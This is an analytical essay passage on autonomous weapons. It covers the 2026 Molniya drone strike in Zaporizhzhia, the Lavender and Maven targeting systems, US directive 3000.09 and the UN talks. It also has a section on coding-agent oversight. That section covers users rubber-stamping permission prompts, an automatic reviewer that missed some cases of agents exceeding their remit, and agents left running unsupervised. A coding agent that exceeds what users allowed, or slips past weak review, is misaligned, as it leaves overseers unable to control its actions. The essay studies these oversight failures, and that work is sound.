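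The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. A silent drone can still receive commands, but its pilot would have no live picture to steer by. The silence is therefore also strong evidence against a pilot in the last seconds, provided that the receivers on the ground could have detected a signal. According to 24 Канал's *Російські дрони "Молнія" переходять на цифровий зв'язок* (2026), Beskrestnov warned in September that Molniyas increasingly carried digital video links, which detectors and listening posts built for analogue video would miss. A mobile phone link would be hard to distinguish from ordinary phone traffic in a city. Neither Meduza nor The Insider specifies which receivers were in use on 6 July or what frequencies they covered.

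Even perfect radio monitoring could only rule out a remote pilot. It could not show that the drone selected its own target, because a drone that flies to a stored position and explodes there is also radio-silent.

### The code

The case that the drone selected a target therefore depends mainly on its software. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer had no encryption. Experts could view its stored terrain images, which would have helped the drone stay on course, and they examined its code. They said the code showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

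A recognition program of this sort usually has a list of categories, a trained model that scores each object in the picture, a minimum score, and a rule for what happens once an object passes it. An investigator could use the list and the rule to work out what the drone could look for and whether a detection could change its course or would only be recorded. To learn what happened on 6 July, the investigator would also need a log from that flight showing the objects detected, their scores and the steering commands that followed. Meduza and The Insider mention no such log.

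The missing log matters because the drone apparently never reached its target. According to The Insider, the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. It may have locked onto a tank behind the building, mistaken something else for a tank, or still been following its stored route. The point of impact is consistent with all three, and a list of categories can't show which one happened.

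### What people had already decided

Some retellings give the software a larger role than the evidence supports. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an incident summary labelled as AI-generated, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station" and calls this one of the first confirmed cases. In the fuller accounts, operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software chose only an object there.

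| Decision | Who apparently made it | Basis for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| To attack petrol stations | Russian commanders | Repeated strikes on stations in several cities |
| To attack this station | The crew or planners who programmed the flight | The account of Ukrainian officials and specialists |
| What kinds of object to attack | The people who trained and loaded the software | The categories in the code |
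| Which object at the station to hit | The software, if it got that far | Inference from the code and the missing link |
| Whether to go ahead with customers present | The people who launched it, without being able to see them | The missing link |

If the crew had chosen only an area, the software would have selected the target, whether a petrol station, a depot or a parked lorry. A crew that programs a flight to one station has already decided which customers and staff to endanger, and the software's choice of a tank moves the explosion by perhaps a few dozen metres. Stored terrain images of a narrow route ending at the station would support the officials' account, while images of a whole district would suggest that the software searched for a target.

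Beskrestnov's later description fits either possibility. He said that the new Molniyas carried the parameters of the required targets, meaning particular buildings and vehicles, according to Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026).

The wider pattern of attacks makes it likely that people chose petrol stations as a class of target. UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* (2026) reports that on 7 June a drone set fire to liquefied gas tanks at another station in the city. UNN also reported that a further strike on a station killed one person on 9 July. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) reports that the governor of the northern region of Sumy counted 13 attacks on petrol stations in June and said that Russia wanted to disrupt logistics and fuel supplies.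 The pattern doesn't prove that a crew picked each station, because drones trained to find gas tanks would also repeatedly end up at petrol stations, but in that case people made the choice when they trained the software.

By the officials' account, the software's choice of a tank may not have affected who died. Three people were killed because someone sent an armed drone to a working petrol station and it then hit the wrong thing. Because the drone had no link to a pilot, nobody had a last chance to see the customers and turn it away, though a pilot ordered to attack the station might have carried on.

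### Other explanations

The Ukrainian examiners found no antenna. If their description is accurate, a pilot could not have controlled the intact drones and probably did not control the fatal one. This applies even to control through a relay. According to Lenta.ru, Beskrestnov wrote in July that Russia had begun using another drone, the long-range Gerbera, to control Molniyas. A relay in the air could extend a pilot's reach well beyond the front, but the Molniya would still need an antenna to receive the relayed commands.

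A more plausible alternative is that the drone was flying to a fixed destination. That would explain the silence, the missing antenna, the terrain images and the arrival at a petrol station without any target selection. It doesn't explain why the computer also held software for recognising targets, unless the crew had switched that function off or were only collecting data. Given the code, the drone was more likely meant to select its final target, but the only public evidence of what the code contains is the Ukrainian examiners' account.

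The drone could have been autonomous even if it misidentified its target, since software that attacks the wrong object has still selected it. It could also have been autonomous if the attack on civilians was deliberate, because a crew can choose a civilian site and leave the aiming to a computer. A finding that the drone was autonomous would therefore not show that the deaths were accidental.

It is probable that nobody was steering the drone, and fairly probable that it could select a target. It is still uncertain whether it had selected one before it hit the building. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, a weaker claim than the headline. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone causing civilian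 deaths. A CSIS study had already mentioned "civilian casualties" from the V2U, though these may have been injuries rather than deaths. Semafor's and Bondar's claims cover only Russian drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that a Ukrainian drone maker said ten autonomous drones killed soldiers in a 2024 attack, but that case depends on one side's testimony about its own weapon.

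Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports an official Russian response to the findings. Russian media have shown little wish to deny that such drones exist. *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published by the state-funded outlet Life.ru, presented the Molniya without an antenna as a sign of progress in the defence industry. But Life.ru and Lenta.ru were both quoting Beskrestnov, so their articles repeat the Ukrainian evidence and don't corroborate it.

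### What a firm finding would need

Outside investigators could test most of the Ukrainian account if they had access to:

- the remains of the fatal drone, with a record of who had held them since the strike
- a complete copy of its computer's storage, made before anyone analysed it, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes
- any flight log, and the recognition software itself, which they could run on an identical module with pictures of the station
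- the original radio recordings, with times, frequencies and the range of each receiver
- every other wreck from the same wave, including any that had a control link

The fingerprint matters because anyone who can read files on an unprotected computer can usually also alter them, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for proof that nobody had. Ukraine has a good reason not to publish everything, since Russia could learn which weaknesses Ukrainian specialists had found. But Ukraine could still let a few trusted outsiders examine the material in private.

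Future wreckage may contain much less evidence. If a crew encrypts the storage and keeps the key only in memory that is erased when the power fails, investigators will recover a computer they can't read. A program could also delete its target categories and log shortly before impact. Investigators would still find a camera, a computer and no antenna, but the same could be true of a drone flying to a fixed point. A crew could also fit a fake antenna, connected to nothing, for a few dollars.

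## Approving every action: target lists and coding agents

Software that recommends bombing targets or runs commands on a programmer's computer usually needs a person to approve each strike or command. If the person does nothing, the action doesn't go ahead, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. That gives them a chance to stop it, whereas nobody could have called off the drone over Zaporizhzhia in its last seconds. But the record shows a human decision for every approved action, whether or not the person thought about it.

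### Lavender and the twenty seconds

Lavender is an Israeli military system that rates people in Gaza by how likely they seem to belong to an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported how intelligence officers used the ratings early in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Before the war, the army had allowed assassinations only of senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, but Lavender listed up to 37,000 people.

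The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. An officer quoted by Ednews handled dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

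According to Abraham, the army knew the list contained mistakes. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software right in about 90% of cases. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking a target's sex could catch such a mistake only when the software had picked out a woman, not when it had confused a militant with another man of the same name.

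At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same time. Some strikes may have been urgent, but if the testimony is accurate, officers lacked time largely because of staffing and priorities.

Everything reported about how officers used the list rests on anonymous testimony. +972 Magazine (2024) identifies its six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, only by an initial. They took part in the work they described, which makes them more believable about their own conduct. But six people can't show how a whole army behaved, and the 20-second figure may apply to only some of the six. Many outlets repeated the figures, but they all drew on the same interviews and so added no evidence. Human Rights Watch also used public statements by Israeli officials,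 which help establish what kind of system Lavender is but not how long anyone looked at a name.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement the Guardian published, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

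The military has described a related system, the Gospel, in similar terms. In the machine translation that DiNapoli quotes, the Gospel makes a recommendation to a researcher, and the goal is a "full match" between that recommendation and the identification humans make. A full match is strong evidence for the recommendation if the researcher reaches her own conclusion before seeing it. If she sees the recommendation first, she could produce a full match by agreeing with everything.

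Both accounts could be partly true, because the directives set out what officers should do and the testimony describes what some of them did. Snook found the same kind of gap between orders and practice in operations over northern Iraq. But the accounts conflict on whether officers treated Lavender's output as a list of targets. Investigators could probably settle this from the system's log if it recorded when an officer opened each file, what he looked at and when he approved the strike.

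One officer told Abraham that he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, because everyone there had lost people on 7 October. His doubt about human judgement in those weeks was reasonable, and it would justify comparing the machine's mistakes with soldiers' mistakes. But someone who has stopped trusting his own judgement is a weak check on the machine.

### American targeting software

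There is better evidence about how many targets American forces process than about how long each approval takes. Most of it concerns the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to put satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Image-recognition software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each. A user selects one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could attack it, and orders the strike from the same screen.

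In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps' goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the exercises by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At that rate, 20 people working separately would have 72 seconds per decision. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it gained large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards.

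Maven's heaviest use so far has been in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book about the programme, put the total at more than 12,000 by early April.

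These numbers don't determine how long a person spends on each target. Suppose ten people are on duty around the clock to approve targets. If they must examine all 5,000 targets the software can process in a day, they have less than three minutes for each. If they examine only the 400 that aircraft will strike, they have 36 minutes for each. The stage at which a person examines the target therefore matters a great deal, as does whether that person can see what the software based its suggestion on.

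Manson reports that at that stage one Army artillery targeter, who had begun as a sceptic, came to trust the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the system had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and he may have been confirming that an object was a vehicle rather than authorising an attack on it. But a commander who later approves the strike will see a target that a human has already accepted, and may reasonably assume that the human checked it.

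Several people normally work on a target before the US military strikes it. Defense One (2026) lists an intelligence staff that compiles possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, a specialist who matches weapons to targets, a lawyer who advises the commander, and planners who turn the results into orders. This gives more people a chance to object than the process in the Lavender testimony. But if they all rely on the same database, an error in it reaches all of them, which makes them a weaker safeguard than their number suggests.

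On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding shows that a process with human approval, legal advice and lists of protected buildings can still fail, though it doesn't show whether software proposed the target.

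CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. According to DefenseScoop, he did not name the systems involved. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. Cooper is probably right that a person gives the order, but his statement doesn't show how much that person knows.

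Supporters argue that the software should improve human judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the original project, told an interviewer that his staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could think harder about each target. An army can also use the saved time to handle more targets with fewer people, and the published figures all measure that. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, but it gives figures only for speed, staffing and volume.

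Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, is more doubtful. She argues that such software shortens the time for deliberation and reinforces automation bias and a preference for action over inaction. She also thinks the software helps make a reduced human role seem normal, as she and Watts argued about air defence systems. Her evidence comes from published accounts, including Abraham's, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

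### Coding agents that ask first

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use online services. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was originally set to show the user each command or file change it proposed and wait for permission before going ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97%.

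To find out whether users were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

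Anthropic compared the testers with an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that checks each proposed action. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the reviewer had let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Some of the decline over a session may also occur because testers who click without reading reach fifty prompts sooner. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it also reports that business users of the automatic mode complete about 25% more pieces of code for review. Still, real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the software.

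On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The reviewer allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Users therefore get fewer approval requests, and each is more likely to matter.

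In an earlier test, automatic review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic wrote that switching to automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

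### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Many users had stopped approving each step before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including 500,000 Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. An AI model classified the material because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

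Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn is the work it does after an instruction), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

The rise in interruptions suggests that at least some experienced users had moved from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when needed. If they had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less. In Patriot's terms, they had switched from consent to veto. That can be better supervision if it frees them to think about where the work is going, but it also means the agent carries on when nobody is watching.

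Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often for reasons other than better oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Beginners may interrupt less because the agent keeps stopping to ask them for permission, and they can block an action by refusing. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the figures may partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in individuals.

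Not all interruptions are oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would be correcting the agent in only about 3% of its turns.

Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correcting. So neither a rise nor a fall in the intervention rate shows by itself whether people are neglecting their role. Researchers would need to know whether users interrupt more often when the agent is about to do something harmful than when it is working properly, and whether they do so in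 time.

It is becoming harder to guarantee that someone has time to review each action. The longest 0.1% of agents' uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, research agents now run overnight and engineers review the results in the morning. The engineers control what happens to the finished work, but nobody is available to stop a command while they sleep.

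### What a 97% approval rate can hide

We would expect a careful supervisor of a good machine to have a high approval rate. If two commands in a hundred are harmful and the user refuses exactly those two, she approves 98%. A user who refuses two at random also approves 98%, but will usually miss both harmful ones. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands or users may have read fewer commands before approving them.

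Anthropic has a more telling comparison. The users who refuse 3% of commands reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts forward before it starts work. Evidently they are willing to say no. A plan describes what the agent means to do in ordinary language, and it arrives before anyone has invested much in it, whereas a command may be a line of code in the middle of a task. (People may also reject plans for reasons of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.)

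Cases in which the reviewer should have refused would give stronger evidence that approval had become a formality. The planted commands provide that evidence for the testers, and the decline after fifty prompts suggests that repetition was part of the problem. An army could run a similar test in training by adding civilians to a practice target list, provided the exercise could never lead to a real strike. It could also check its logs to see whether officers spend longer on doubtful targets and open the intelligence behind them. Spending twenty seconds on every file would be more worrying than averaging twenty seconds across many quick decisions and a few long ones.

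Refusals are informative too, if someone records the reasons. An officer who rejects a target because a family has moved into the building has used information the software lacked. If every refusal is based on the target's sex, the officer is applying a rule the software could apply by itself.

### Approving a strike and approving a command

| | Target lists | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds a person in the Lavender testimony; unknown for American forces | As long as the user likes, while the agent waits |
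| Information | A suggested target, often with little view of the reasons | The exact command, though its effects may be hard to foresee |
| Workload | Dozens a day in the Lavender testimony | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day |
| Cost of refusing | A lost chance to attack, and a slower campaign | A short delay, after which the agent usually tries something else |
| Reversibility | None for the people killed | Usually possible, with some serious exceptions |

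The testers could see the command and take as long as they liked over the prompt. They could have refused the command with almost no consequences, yet nearly nine in ten approved it. More time alone would therefore not be enough for targeting officers if they still faced a long series of suggestions that were nearly always right. The Lavender testimony gives little reason to assume that high stakes keep people attentive, even though an officer deciding whether to kill someone has far more reason to be careful than a paid tester.

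DiNapoli would judge control by whether the person can understand and shape the outcome. He imagines an intelligence analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. She controls her request, but if she doesn't understand how the system chose the targets, her control over the result may be illusory. A programmer can usually judge a coding agent's output better, because she can run the code and see whether it works. An officer can't test a target that way before the strike, and the aftermath may not show who was killed.

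The choice between approving actions in advance and intervening later depends mostly on whether the actions can be reversed. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument is fairly strong for code, because a supervisor who notices a mistake late can usually repair it. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared irreversible. But the sample included almost a million actions, so that is still about 8,000, and it would make sense to reserve human approval for actions like these.

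A strike that kills people always belongs in that group. Nobody can supervise it by watching the results and stepping in afterwards, so the argument for dropping approvals does not carry over from software to targeting. The argument for having fewer approvals still applies, because an officer who has to examine ten targets properly, with the underlying intelligence and a real option to refuse, controls more of what happens than one who clicks through hundreds. The army would then have to accept that some targets wait, and it would lose most of the gain in speed that Maven's users report.

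## US weapons policy and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, and it counts an officer who routinely clicks "accept" as selecting targets, just like one who studies every file. The Pentagon first issued the policy in 2012 as Directive 3000.09 and replaced the text in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty and criticises much of the directive, acknowledges that the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

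### Three classes of weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype designed to let operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon onto its target, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

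These classes don't correspond to whether a person supervises the weapon. Under the directive, a battery that fires unless its supervising operator objects is autonomous. A homing missile that nobody can recall is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

The definitions also refer to what designers intended, which an observer can't see. If jamming cuts an operator-supervised weapon off from its supervisor, human control becomes nominal, but the weapon stays in the same class because its designers intended the supervisor to be able to stop it.

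Whatever its class, a weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but it leaves inspectors without a measurable standard. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text, although many people assume that the policy requires one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase was absent from Pentagon policy then too.

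### The clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, such as by jamming, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that nobody had selected beforehand.

The 2023 directive does not contain this clause, but other provisions have some of the same effect. A drone built to choose its own targets when jammed has an intended autonomous mode, so it no longer qualifies as purely semi-autonomous and normally needs approval from senior officials. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed drone cannot get that input, so in that case it would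 have to end the attack.

These provisions are still weaker than the old clause. The 2012 text prohibited a particular design for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but officials can approve that design as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text. The limits on time and area take effect only when a weapon would exceed them, and a drone that loses its link and picks a new target a minute later on the same stretch of road might stay well within both.

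### A locked target and a search area

Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a lorry on her screen, and jamming then cuts the link. Both versions of the directive would let the drone continue, because it is still semi-autonomous, as it was when she locked the target. They would let it continue even if she had approved a blurred square she couldn't identify, because the definition of semi-autonomous doesn't depend on how much she knew about the target.

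A drone told to attack any armoured vehicle in a given area is autonomous, because a general class of target does not count as a specific target group under the US directive. The same drone may count as semi-autonomous if the commander sends it after a particular column of tanks that a scout has just reported. Its classification can therefore depend on what the commander knew when she launched it. The semi-autonomous category also includes some munitions that lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to make it as likely as possible that the weapon will encounter only the selected targets.

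Just Security describes a harder case. A unit launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If each tank can drive at 20 kilometres an hour in any direction, the tanks could be anywhere within about 9 square kilometres after five minutes, and within about 140 after 20 minutes. The larger the area, the more likely the drones are to find tanks the commander never selected, but the directive sets no point at which the original selection expires.

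| Situation | Probable class under the 2023 text | What an outsider would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers a drone by cable until impact | Outside the directive, which exempts manually guided munitions | Whether the pilot steered it to the end |
| A pilot locks a vehicle and the link then fails | Semi-autonomous | Whether she marked it before the link failed |
| The drone loses that vehicle and attacks another | Autonomous if designers intended this, otherwise a malfunction | What the designers intended |
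| A drone searches for a particular column | Semi-autonomous, at least until the column scatters | What the commander knew at launch |
| A drone searches for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous | Its orders and the target categories in its software |
| A battery fires unless its operator objects | Operator-supervised autonomous | Which mode it was in |

The Pentagon could apply the directive's distinction in most of these cases by examining its own records, but a foreign government or someone standing beside the road could not, because none of these facts is visible from outside the weapon.

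### Approval, exemptions and the 2026 rewrite

An article in War on the Rocks emphasises that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) includes aircraft among these targets. The mistaken shots at a Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003 therefore came from a kind of weapon that can be exempt.

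Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out another change in this exemption. The earlier text required people to be located with a supervised weapon, so they could walk over and shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text allows a weapon elsewhere on a network to provide the defence. This may protect the operators, but their ability to stop the weapon then depends on a link that can fail.

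A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially from what officials approved. This requirement may be the directive's best protection against gradual change, because a software update can move a weapon into a different class without altering its appearance. But it depends on the armed services submitting the weapon for review, and people can disagree about what counts as substantial. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

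Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of reviews could mean that the United States had built no autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories, or that officials had exempted some weapons that should have been reviewed.

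On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. The order aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Congress may also set its own rules, since a Senate panel has approved some, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

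CSIS wants the new directive to cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles. It argues that the decision to kill is moving into programs that combine sensor data, choose targets and assign weapons to them, and that a definition focused on the munition misses this shift. CSIS is right about the shift, but its own definition would still cover only software that attacks without further human intervention. It would not address nominal control, because it would leave out a system in which an officer approves each strike in 20 seconds.

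### When a human in the loop is the wrong safeguard

The War on the Rocks article argues that policy should emphasise the human judgement involved in authorising force before anyone deploys a weapon. American forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, where a weapon that needs approval over a jammed link is useless. A commander planning an attack may also have better information than a pilot watching a broken video feed, and can consult a lawyer, study a map, and take an hour to decide. If a pilot can only approve what the software shows her, removing her may reduce real control very little, and the record will no longer give the impression that someone checked the target at the last moment.

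The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, whereas a bullet follows a known path. A commander's advance judgement therefore becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches or the wider the area it covers.

Both arguments can be right about different weapons. A commander can predict fairly well what a missile will find when it searches for warships in an empty stretch of ocean, but much less well what a drone will find over a supply road near a town. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. A radar signal is easier to recognise than a fighter among civilians, but a radar can stand next to a hospital, which the Harpy won't detect. A human in the loop is most valuable where such surprises are likely and the person could see them. Where they are likely but the person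 can't see them, neither the commander's prediction nor a human in the loop is a good safeguard, and the better choice may be not to launch.

### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. These states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2016 they set up an expert group on the subject, which has gradually put together a draft text.

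The 2025 UN draft described an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without an operator intervening in those tasks. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such a definition doesn't settle whether a nominal controller counts as intervening. If pressing an approval button is enough, a manufacturer could take a weapon outside the definition by adding one, even if the person pressing it couldn't see the target. The requirement for judgement and control would help only if it also applied to weapons with such a button.

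The pairing of "judgement" with "control" reflects a long dispute. According to Human Rights Watch, American delegates have repeatedly objected to the word "control", and the Pentagon deleted several references to it from its directive in 2023. An official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference matters in the case of the jammed drone, where the pilot exercises judgement by studying a lorry carefully and locking onto it but has no control once the link fails.

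The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for its Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, according to Jurist. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

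The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. It had argued in a 2024 paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), which blames Russia's opposition in particular for weakening the outcome.

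Most participating governments wanted more, arguing that existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In early 2023, Human Rights Watch had counted more than 70 that considered a new treaty necessary. The two counts use different criteria, but support has probably grown. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

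Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward. In KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road". Thöni has a point, because the experts can now work on an instrument and settle its definitions before states argue over its legal status. But opponents of binding rules can still block them in 2028, and AI targeting became routine on some Ukrainian drones in about half the time the expert group now has.

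Human Rights Watch would have a treaty do three things:

- ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control
- ban autonomous weapons that target people
- require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons

The second would probably be the easiest to check, because it depends partly on the target categories in a weapon's software. Examiners in Ukraine say they found such categories in the Molniya drones. The first and third depend on what a person knew and could do at the time, which no part of a weapon records by itself.

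### Why counting weapons reveals little

Inspectors can check a nuclear arms treaty by counting missiles and silos, which are large, expensive and hard to hide, but counting drones would not show how many are autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising, though Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must decide whether to attack each target. The drone was therefore reportedly semi-autonomous because its owners chose to use it that way, even though it could be autonomous.

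Disputes about past incidents are hard to settle for the same reason. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. The drone's manufacturer maintains that a human operator carries out its strikes. Examining an undamaged Kargu-2 would not settle the dispute, which is about how people used it.

Inspecting software would reveal more, but a state could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Armed forces would also be reluctant to show a rival how their weapons recognise targets, since the rival could use that knowledge to fool the weapons.

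Inspectors could ask for a less intrusive document, the "state transition matrix" mentioned in the American directive. It sets out how a weapon can move from one operating state to another, and testers are supposed to check each new state. The matrix might show, for example, that a drone moves from "awaiting operator" to "searching" when its link fails. An inspector could learn this without seeing the recognition software, but she would still need proof that the matrix describes the drones in service.

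### Sealed engagement records

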